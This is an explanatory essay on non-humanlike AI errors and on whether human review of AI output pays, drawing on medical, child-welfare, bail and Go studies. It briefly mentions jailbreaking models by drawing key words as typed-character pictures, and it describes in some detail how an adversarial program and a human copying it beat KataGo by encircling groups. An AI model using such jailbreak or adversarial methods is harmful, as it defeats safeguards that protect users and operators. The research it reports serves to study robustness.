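# Non-humanlike AI errors and the case for human sanity checks

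## What a non-humanlike error is, and when a human check pays

A non-humanlike error is a mistake by an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a case that competent people rarely get wrong. Such errors matter mostly because hospitals, law firms, schools and carmakers must decide whether a person should check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. A common argument for keeping that check is that someone has to catch the occasional nonsensical output.

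*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 544 questions that people find easy. One question comes with a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. The paper contrasts such errors with AI's gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams. The mug example doesn't show that such failures are common, because the researchers, who work at Google, kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and the five best models still gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries.

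### The dispute over the reviewer

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that for much of medicine there will soon be no good reason to keep a human checker when the AI is right more often. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* also rejects the usual compromise, a doctor working with AI. It argues that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, a human corrector is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". It gives two reasons, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises. People distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do this most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they would need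 to correct it.

The essay relies on a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. They repeated the analysis for newer, generative systems in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). The shortfall was 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the earlier study, although people working with AI still beat people working without it by a good margin.

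The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". Another physician, Ranji, replied to the essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that much of its evidence comes from simulated patients. Ranji cited a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Both sides have something at stake. One of Emanuel's co-authors has invested in OpenAI, another runs an AI health company, and the association represents doctors.

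Ranji's reply counts against the claim that AI gives patients better care. It counts less against the narrower claim that people make results worse when they correct an AI that outperforms them. A bigger problem for the narrower claim is that the pooled experiments compare average performance, which barely changes if the AI makes a fatal mistake once in ten thousand cases.

### Kinds of error

A gross error is a mistake that a competent person can recognise without redoing the work. At a school in Baltimore County, weapon-detection software mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun. The district's security staff looked at the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it, according to Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025). A plausible error looks like a correct answer, and people find it only by checking sources or redoing the work. An example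 would be a drug dose that is within the normal range but wrong for the patient. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), such errors stay hidden through a combination of fluent wording and laborious verification.

Average accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right, regardless of how much harm each mistake does. A system that handles 99 of 100 prescriptions correctly scores 99% whether the hundredth contains a misspelt street name or a fatal dose. A tail error is a rare mistake that does far more harm than the typical one, and the Doritos alert became one. The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled and asked the school's resource officer to step in. The officer called the local police, who arrived in about eight cars, by the student's account, and handcuffed the student at gunpoint.

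Error overlap is the extent to which two judges fail on the same cases. The less their errors overlap, the more each can correct the other. Two proofreaders who learned spelling from the same faulty dictionary will miss many of the same mistakes, and AI models' errors also overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both err, and reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. This is a reason to have a person check a model's work instead of relying only on a second model.

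Some errors have outside causes. An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses in order to make a system fail, such as a spam message worded to get past a filter. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it now handles, such as when a car's software was trained on sunny roads and must now handle snow.

Whether an AI error looks absurd depends on who sees it. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* that in January 2026 the US National Weather Service posted an AI-made wind map of Idaho with two places that don't exist, Orangeotild and Whata Bod. An Idaho resident would notice the fake names, which a stranger could miss. Kelly and colleagues included the observer's reaction in their criteria for selecting questions. Under the criterion they call "Shock Value", a question qualified only if a leading model's failure on it would look absurd given everything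 else the model can do.

These errors are shocking because people expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's do, and anyone who can do graduate mathematics can also count mugs. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalize from a model's successes and failures to other tasks. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because people misjudge where it will succeed.

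Some human errors would look odd to an observer with a machine's strengths. In Kelly and colleagues' human trials, one question concerned a made-up historical event, and three of the four people who tried it answered with a treaty that really exists. On another question, three of four slipped up when picking out the capital letters in a sentence. People and models also share some weaknesses. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that replacing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem can shift the accuracy of both, so a strange mistake by a model isn't necessarily non-humanlike.

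An AI error's absurdity, its rarity and the system's confidence in it are separate properties. Rarity is how seldom the error occurs, confidence is how firmly the system states or scores its answer, and absurdity is how senseless the answer seems to a person. A weak model can make absurd mistakes often, and a model can hedge an absurd answer. A wrong dose can be rare and confidently stated but still look sensible.

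### Mistakes without warning signs

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders explain why such errors are hard to guard against. They observe that human mistakes follow patterns that other people know. These mistakes come at the edge of someone's knowledge, and they cluster, so one calculus mistake probably means more. They get worse with fatigue and distraction, and the person who makes them will often admit to not knowing the subject. Societies have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades over repeated work, and hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterward.

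Schneier and Sanders argue that LLM errors lack the patterns of human errors. A model may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will give both answers with the same confidence. If they are right, a supervisor who focuses on difficult cases, work done late in a shift, and answers the worker hesitates over is looking in the wrong places. They propose research into training models to make more humanlike mistakes and into new safeguards for the mistakes models make now. One such safeguard is to ask a model the same question many times in different words and combine the answers, though a human expert would not tolerate the repetition.

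Some AI errors resemble human ones. Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answer, and survey researchers see the same effect in people. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules resemble ordinary social engineering, such as pretending to be someone else. Other tricks wouldn't fool a person. One group got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing key words as pictures made of typed characters.

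Later work has complicated the claim that AI errors are scattered. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple text filters caught 51.7% of the errors that one small model made in a language for compilers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that models' mistakes in mathematical solutions cluster more tightly than people's. Kelly and colleagues' results are mixed. They grouped their questions in families of four close variants, and a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. But different models tended to fail the same variant, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same one.

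The errors have a structure, but it does not match the topics a person would sort them by. An engineer can find that structure in thousands of logged failures. A reviewer checking a single answer usually cannot, and Schneier and Sanders's description still holds up well for that reviewer.

How hard people find a question is at best a partial guide to whether a model will get it wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested models up to GPT-4, now several generations old. Within a given kind of task, models made more errors on questions people perceived as harder, but almost no task had questions so easy that errors disappeared. Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of task and found the reverse relation, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction,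 which models almost always solve, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Both findings can hold, because longer sums are harder for people and models alike, but the kinds of task that are hardest for people can be among the easiest for models. The reverse relation is probably weaker in everyday use, since Kelly and colleagues wrote every candidate question to make models fail.

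There is more evidence that AI errors come without signs of ignorance. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions, while their successors gave plausible wrong answers instead. Among the 2026 models, Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count how often the models hedge when they are right, so we don't know whether a hedge is a sign of error.

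### The argument for a sanity check

A sanity check is a brief human review meant to stop gross errors, not to redo the decision. The argument for having one rests on four premises:

1. Capable AI systems still make non-humanlike errors.
2. People recognise those errors when they see them.
3. Reviewers keep looking, even after a long run of correct answers.
4. The harm that reviewers prevent exceeds the harm of their own wrong corrections.

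Nine cases, from statistical prediction and Go programs to driverless cars and medical readers, test these premises, which can fail separately. Plausible errors are a problem for the second premise, and Zhou and colleagues found that it often failed. Their participants, mostly non-experts, regularly accepted wrong answers as right. Only easy additions and a range of anagrams, which are simple to verify, were reasonably safe. Emanuel's essay attacks the fourth premise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, addresses the same worry with a framework under which human oversight should reduce the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those from the AI.

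A human check works only if the reviewer's correction reaches whoever acts on the output. In the Baltimore County case, the reviewers recognised the error and acted on it, but the police came anyway.

### The value of a check

We can express the fourth premise as arithmetic. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate), and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones (the false-override rate). Let L1 be the loss from an AI error, L2 the loss from a wrong override, and *k* the resources used to review one case.

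With no reviewer, the expected loss per case is *e*·L1. With a reviewer there is still a loss from the errors that slip through, *e*(1 − *c*)·L1, a new loss from the right answers that the reviewer spoils, (1 − *e*)*f*·L2, and the cost *k*. Subtracting the second situation from the first gives the net value of the check:

V = *e*·*c*·L1 − (1 − *e*)·*f*·L2 − *k*

A human check can increase the number of wrong answers when the AI rarely errs. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 1% of its right answers. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 50 wrong answers and spoils 99 right ones, so the number of wrong answers rises from 100 to 149. If every mistake costs 100, whoever makes it, the check saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.50 per case and loses 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99, for a net loss of 0.49 per case before paying the reviewer.

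Now suppose that a wrong override causes a loss of only 10, perhaps because it leads to an unnecessary second scan, whereas the AI's error would have meant a missed tumour. The second term falls to about 0.10 and the check gains 0.40 per case, even though the reviewer makes the same mistakes as before.

When the two losses are equal, the check can be worthwhile only if *c*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and at 0.1%, more than 999 times. Emanuel and his co-authors are right that, with the reviewer and the losses held fixed, a more accurate AI makes human review less worthwhile.

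Reviewers may improve with practice, though. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave this feedback had tentatively better results, but a comparison across studies only hints that practice can raise *c* or lower *f*.

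*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for reading financial documents. Review is worthwhile when the AI's error rate exceeds *r* + *k*/L, where L is the loss from any error and *r* is the error rate that remains after review. If *r* = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f* and L1 and L2 both equal L, this rule is equivalent to V > 0. The formula for V separates missed errors from newly made ones, which the tumour example needs because the two cause different losses.

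The time a review takes can by itself determine whether the review is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with AI reviewers in which a full check of a brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Even a flawless reviewer, with *c* = 1 and *f* = 0, saves time only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

### A veto or a second opinion

A single catch rate can hide a large gap between how often a reviewer catches gross errors and how often they catch plausible ones. Suppose that 20% of the AI's errors are gross and the reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other 80% are plausible and the reviewer catches 10%. The overall catch rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and more than two-thirds of the errors caught are gross.

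That suggests giving the reviewer a smaller job. In a full second opinion, the reviewer judges every case afresh and replaces the AI's answer whenever they disagree. A reviewer with only a veto may stop obvious nonsense but must let plausible errors through. Right answers seldom look like nonsense, so the false-override rate should be much lower with a veto, here falling from 1% to an assumed 0.05%. The AI again errs on 1% of cases, and the values leave out the cost of review.

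| Per 10,000 cases | No review | Full second opinion | Veto on obvious nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross errors corrected, of 20 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Plausible errors corrected, of 80 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 99 | 5 |
| Wrong answers at the end | 100 | 173 | 87 |
| Value per case, both losses 100 | 0 | −0.73 | +0.13 |
| Value per case, L1 = 100 and L2 = 10 | 0 | +0.16 | +0.18 |

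Replacing the veto with a full second opinion corrects 8 more errors but spoils 94 more answers. It also takes longer, since the reviewer must make a fresh judgement instead of glancing at the answer. With these numbers, and leaving aside the effort of review, the full second opinion is better only when a wrong override does less than about 8.5% as much harm as an AI error.

The veto's advantage depends on the assumed false-override rate of 0.05%. With equal losses, the advantage disappears at 0.18%, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects two right answers per thousand eliminates it. The psychologist Paul Meehl objected that people allowed to override an accurate formula find too many exceptions. Only measured catch and false-override rates can show whether real reviewers stay under the limit. Gross errors also may not be the most harmful ones. A plausible wrong dose can kill, while the invented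 towns in Idaho were a gross error that probably did little harm.

Most organisations don't have the budget for a person to check every case. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that the best policy for a fixed budget is to rank cases by expected saving, which is the chance of an AI error times its cost, minus the cost of review and the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Review starts with the highest-ranked case and stops where the saving reaches zero. The proof assumes that the AI's probability scores are accurate, so that nine in ten cases with a 90% score are positive. Distribution shift and adversarial inputs can make these scores inaccurate.

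Selecting cases for review by the model's uncertainty misses confident errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) defines the value of reviewing a case as the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability. Reviewing a case at 0.5 is therefore worth fifty times as much as reviewing one at 0.99, and if the software scored a bag of crisps as a gun at 0.99, the alert would reach the police without human review. If the scores give no warning of an error, a person has to check every case, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each check takes. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool that extracts fields from documents can be worthwhile even if a person checks all of its output, but that a tool for judgement-heavy work is not, because checking takes nearly as much work as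 deciding.

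## The broken leg: people who override an accurate formula

Letting reviewers veto obvious nonsense helps only if they can tell it from answers they merely doubt. Decades before chatbots, psychologists argued about this for formulas that predicted how patients, students and parolees would behave. Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota gave the best-known example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can see that the prediction is absurd.

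Meehl distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts of a case in their head, from statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same facts. Many of these rules were very simple, such as a weighted sum of a few test scores.

### Why the leg settles the question

Meehl described the example in more detail in a 1957 paper. A sociologist's formula uses a professor's age, academic specialty and introversion score to give the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in the sociologist's sample had one. A person can take a broken leg into account without data on how it affects cinema-going, by knowing that it makes moving about difficult and that going to the cinema involves moving about.

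The broken leg is also much stronger evidence than most reasons for doubting a formula. If the 90% is accurate, the odds are 9 to 1 that the man goes out. To make staying at home the better bet, a new fact must be more than nine times as common among people who stay in as among similar people who go out. A freshly broken leg is easily that much more common. Tiredness after work might be only twice as common among those who stay in, which would lower the odds to 4.5 to 1, so he would still probably go out. Against an accurate 99% prediction, the new fact would have to be more than 99 times as common.

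Two observers will also agree that the man has a plaster cast, but they may disagree about whether he has seemed withdrawn lately. And the formula has not yet taken the broken leg into account. A reviewer who overrides the prediction because the man is an introvert counts his introversion twice, since the formula already includes it.

The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and their rarity also makes the reviewer's contribution hard to measure. If one person in a thousand has a broken leg on a given night, a study of 200 predictions has an 82% chance of including no broken legs.

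The cinema formula fails because it lacks a fact that the reviewer happens to know, whereas a model that miscounts coffee mugs in a picture already has all the information it needs. A reviewer checking a formula therefore needs a separate source of facts as well as common sense.

### Too many broken legs

Meehl thought that people see exceptions like the broken leg far too often, so he did not mean the example as a general licence to override formulas. The evidence collected since 1954 mostly supports him. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons between human judges and statistical rules in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Science, 1989). In virtually all of them, the rule did at least as well as the people.

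One of those comparisons came close to a direct test of overriding. Clinicians used the results of intelligence tests to decide whether patients had a progressive brain disorder. A statistical rule got 83% of new cases right, while inexperienced clinicians got 63% and experienced ones 58%. Among other clinicians, who saw the rule's answer before giving their own, the inexperienced got 68% and the experienced 75%. Seeing the rule's answer therefore raised the experienced clinicians' accuracy by 17 percentage points, but always following it would have added another 8.

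Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a rule make more wrong changes than right ones. They added that clinicians might beat the rule if they overrode it more sparingly, which is essentially the idea behind the veto, but that nobody had studied this adequately.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither was substantially better. The clinicians' experience made little difference. They did relatively worse when the material included an interview, even though clinicians would be most likely to hear about a broken leg in an interview.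 Interviews presumably also give clinicians many vivid details that have no predictive value.

The many ties mean that expert judgement was often about as accurate as the formula, though slower and more expensive. Like the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, these studies compare only average accuracy, which a rare broken leg barely affects. But they do show that people who may depart from a formula whenever they see a reason will often do so for bad reasons.

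### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Experiments on whether professionals notice badly wrong predictions in serious work are hard to run, because researchers can't ethically give false risk scores to, for example, child-protection staff. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally gave such staff wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones.

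The county's call workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 beside each report. Two statistical models use public records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home and the chance that someone will report the family again. The tool displays the highest score for any child in the case. When the removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wanted to drop the report needed a supervisor's approval.

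Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so parts of a family's history could drop out of the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right. For 11,802 reports up to December 2017, the researchers recalculated the score the tool should have displayed and compared it with the score the workers saw. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, and reports about families already under investigation.

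The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the rest. The workers investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

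The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports mistakenly labelled mandatory, only somewhat less than the 66% they investigated of all reports with that label. They were probably right not to investigate some of the correctly labelled reports, because the score measures only risk, and workers also had to consider recent investigations and the county's limited resources.

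The workers' other sources of information matter a great deal here. They had the content of the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Anyone who forms a view from the full records and gives the score only some weight will disagree with wrong scores more often than with correct ones, even without noticing that a score is wrong. The study can't distinguish this from workers actually detecting the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the figures behind each score, which implies that the workers did not find it. They also say that workers might have trusted those figures and stopped looking at the original records.

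The result is therefore good evidence for giving reviewers their own access to the facts, but weaker evidence for having them glance quickly at the output. It may also not hold in the future. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who have never worked without a score would do as well, and Emanuel and his co-authors have the same worry about doctors.

Another limit is that the follow-up visits covered only the families that workers chose to investigate, so they can't identify children whom the county wrongly left alone. More importantly, the study compares the workers' decisions with a corrected score. It shows that people can partly make up for a faulty tool, but not that they would improve on a working one.

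### Bail judges who override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines people overriding a tool that worked as intended. The data cover 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. These judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or free. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

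A points system grades the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, based on factors such as age, criminal record and pending charges. The algorithm recommends detention at grade 6, which covers about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

A raw comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who see more misconduct partly because they release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

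Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

If a judge releases 80% of defendants, M(judge) is the share of those released who miss court or are arrested again. M(algorithm) is the share who would do so if the court instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If these are 18% and 16%, Δ is 2 percentage points, and the judge has chosen worse than the algorithm would have. A judge who is more lenient or stricter than the algorithm's designers, but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm does, has a Δ of zero.

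M(algorithm) is difficult to measure because some defendants with low scores went to jail and had no chance to misbehave. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For each cutoff on the risk score, they looked at how misconduct changed with the judges' release rates, and extended the trend to the point where every defendant below the cutoff goes free.

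The results depend on extending that trend correctly. Ignoring the random assignment and making only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants would show only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But several other ways of extending the trend gave results similar to the main finding, which makes it more credible.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the usual rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The pattern held when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more missed court dates to prevent serious crimes.

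The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information outside the formula. In a survey, they gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The better judges did not override the formula less often, and both groups overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

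Court records fit these answers. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors noted in the risk report. They also overreacted to other defendants' arrests. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they detained more low-risk defendants, and misconduct among those they released did not measurably change.

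Few of these overrides can have been broken-leg cases. A fact that makes an accurate recommendation absurd should be rare, yet the judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. They also had little chance to discover such facts, because they usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they asked the defendant few or no questions. By contrast, the call workers in Allegheny County could look up a family's actual history.

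Angelova and colleagues estimate that about one judge in ten beats the algorithm, but they caution that their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably pick out those judges and let only them override it. They suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the outside information that does predict misconduct.

### Should the law require a human?

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee a government algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 of them and argued that they do more harm than good. According to Green, people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, so the policies prevent little harm but make officials and the public feel safer. Agencies can then adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend, and avoid responsibility when the tools cause harm.

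Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case.

Research on bail gives Green some support. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. One possible reason is that a judge who followed the algorithm is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime. A judge with that incentive to agree with the algorithm is a poor safeguard against its mistakes.

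This is consistent with the finding that judges override too much, because people can follow a recommendation in borderline cases for the protection it gives them and still reject it for bad reasons in other cases.

Defenders of a human check can reply that a narrow veto differs from general discretion. Green's argument is strongest against policies that expect one official to make up for an algorithm's inaccuracy, unfairness and rigidity. An official who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice a bias that shows up only across thousands of cases. The bail judges' record is evidence against that kind of wide discretion, but much weaker evidence against a veto.

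The reply is right about what reviewers can do, but it doesn't address false reassurance. An agency could call a veto human oversight while leaving an unfair formula just as unfair. Reviewers may also use a veto more broadly than intended. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop reports with the mandatory label, and they still dropped a third of them. The county had not told them to reject only absurd scores, so this didn't test such a veto, but it suggests that an extra approval step won't by itself make overrides rare.

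Green's demand for evidence should also apply to a veto. The hotline and bail studies measured what people do with broad discretion, so neither tested people who override an accurate formula only sparingly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that such a test was lacking in 1989.

### Real and imagined broken legs

Reviewers can find an imagined broken leg as convincing as a real one. A fact the formula omits justifies an override only if it predicts misconduct strongly enough to reverse the recommendation. An out-of-state address, which the bail algorithm doesn't use, seems like a good reason to expect a defendant to disappear, but the weaker judges relied on it more than its predictive value justified. Another defendant's violent crime is an even worse reason to override the algorithm, because it isn't a fact about the person in court.

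In Allegheny County, a history of child-welfare cases that the tool had wrongly counted as zero was much closer to a real broken leg. A worker could point to the history in the records, and a colleague could confirm it. It was less conclusive than a plaster cast, since a troubled history doesn't prove that a child is in danger now, but it was still a good reason to distrust a low score.

Experience doesn't reliably teach people when to override a formula, partly because some overrides hide their own results. Someone who predicts that the man with the broken leg will stay at home can find out the next morning. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, so an unnecessary detention looks the same to the judge as a necessary one.

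Organisations can partly correct for this by having reviewers write down the specific fact behind each override before anyone knows the outcome. If the same reason keeps coming up, the organisation can test it against past cases. Designers can add it to the formula if it predicts well, and reviewers should stop using it if it doesn't. A reason that comes up once in a thousand cases is too rare to test this way, so the reviewer has to name a fact that a colleague can confirm, that the formula did not use, and that would make almost anyone reject the prediction.

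## Go programs that beat champions and lose won positions

A person who overrides a formula may know a fact that the formula never received, such as a broken leg. A program that plays the board game Go receives the whole position, so a person can correct it only by judging that position better. The strongest programs judge nearly all positions better than people do. Yet KataGo, one of the best, has repeatedly lost games it was winning easily because it failed to defend a large group of stones that a near-beginner could have saved.

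### Groups, liberties and visits

In Go, one player has black stones and the other white, and they take turns placing one on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

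A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes, because the opponent can't fill both in one move. A group that can't make two eyes, join a safe group or capture its attackers is dead. Dead stones may stay on the board for a hundred moves before anyone captures them, so much of the skill in Go is knowing early which groups are dead.

The programmer David Wu released the Go program KataGo in 2019, and explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes in the board position and outputs plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search then tries the promising moves, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and builds a tree of possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before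 each move.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network plays better with search than alone, so Wu trained the network to predict the moves the two chose together, ran the search with the improved network, and repeated the process many times. The network therefore learned mostly from positions that come up when KataGo plays itself.

### A program trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). It started with a random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Its search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. A random player learns little from losing every game to a champion, so the adversary first played early,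 weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules against KataGo playing without search. KataGo passed because it rated itself far ahead, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% after its last move in all 250 test games, but it won only three. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,600 test games.

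The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got a different adversary, which they call cyclic. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits on each, and it chose a losing move in all five.

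The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

### How KataGo loses a won game

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small white group that was dead by any normal standard. It then played mostly near the edges and let KataGo take over the centre.

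From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's black stones in the top left. Over the next hundred or so moves those stones formed a ring, with white stones both inside and outside it. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with one straightforward move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary's next move made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover.

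In such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Someone who checked only the moves KataGo played with low confidence would have nothing to check until it was too late.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving it nine handicap stones (free moves at the start). A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo itself and Leela Zero, another strong program, when they were set to 100,000 visits per move.

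The attacker builds a small group, lures the program into surrounding it, surrounds the resulting ring, and makes the capture certain before the program defends. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the method as simple enough for an amateur to copy. It still takes some skill, because the attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

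The automated adversary did less well against programs it had never trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are still high for a novice-level player, since even top professionals hardly ever beat these programs. Because their errors overlap with KataGo's, a second Go program would be a poor check on KataGo's moves.

### Three attempts at a defence

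A novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, so it seems retraining should fix a far stronger program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this, then trained new adversaries against each improved program.

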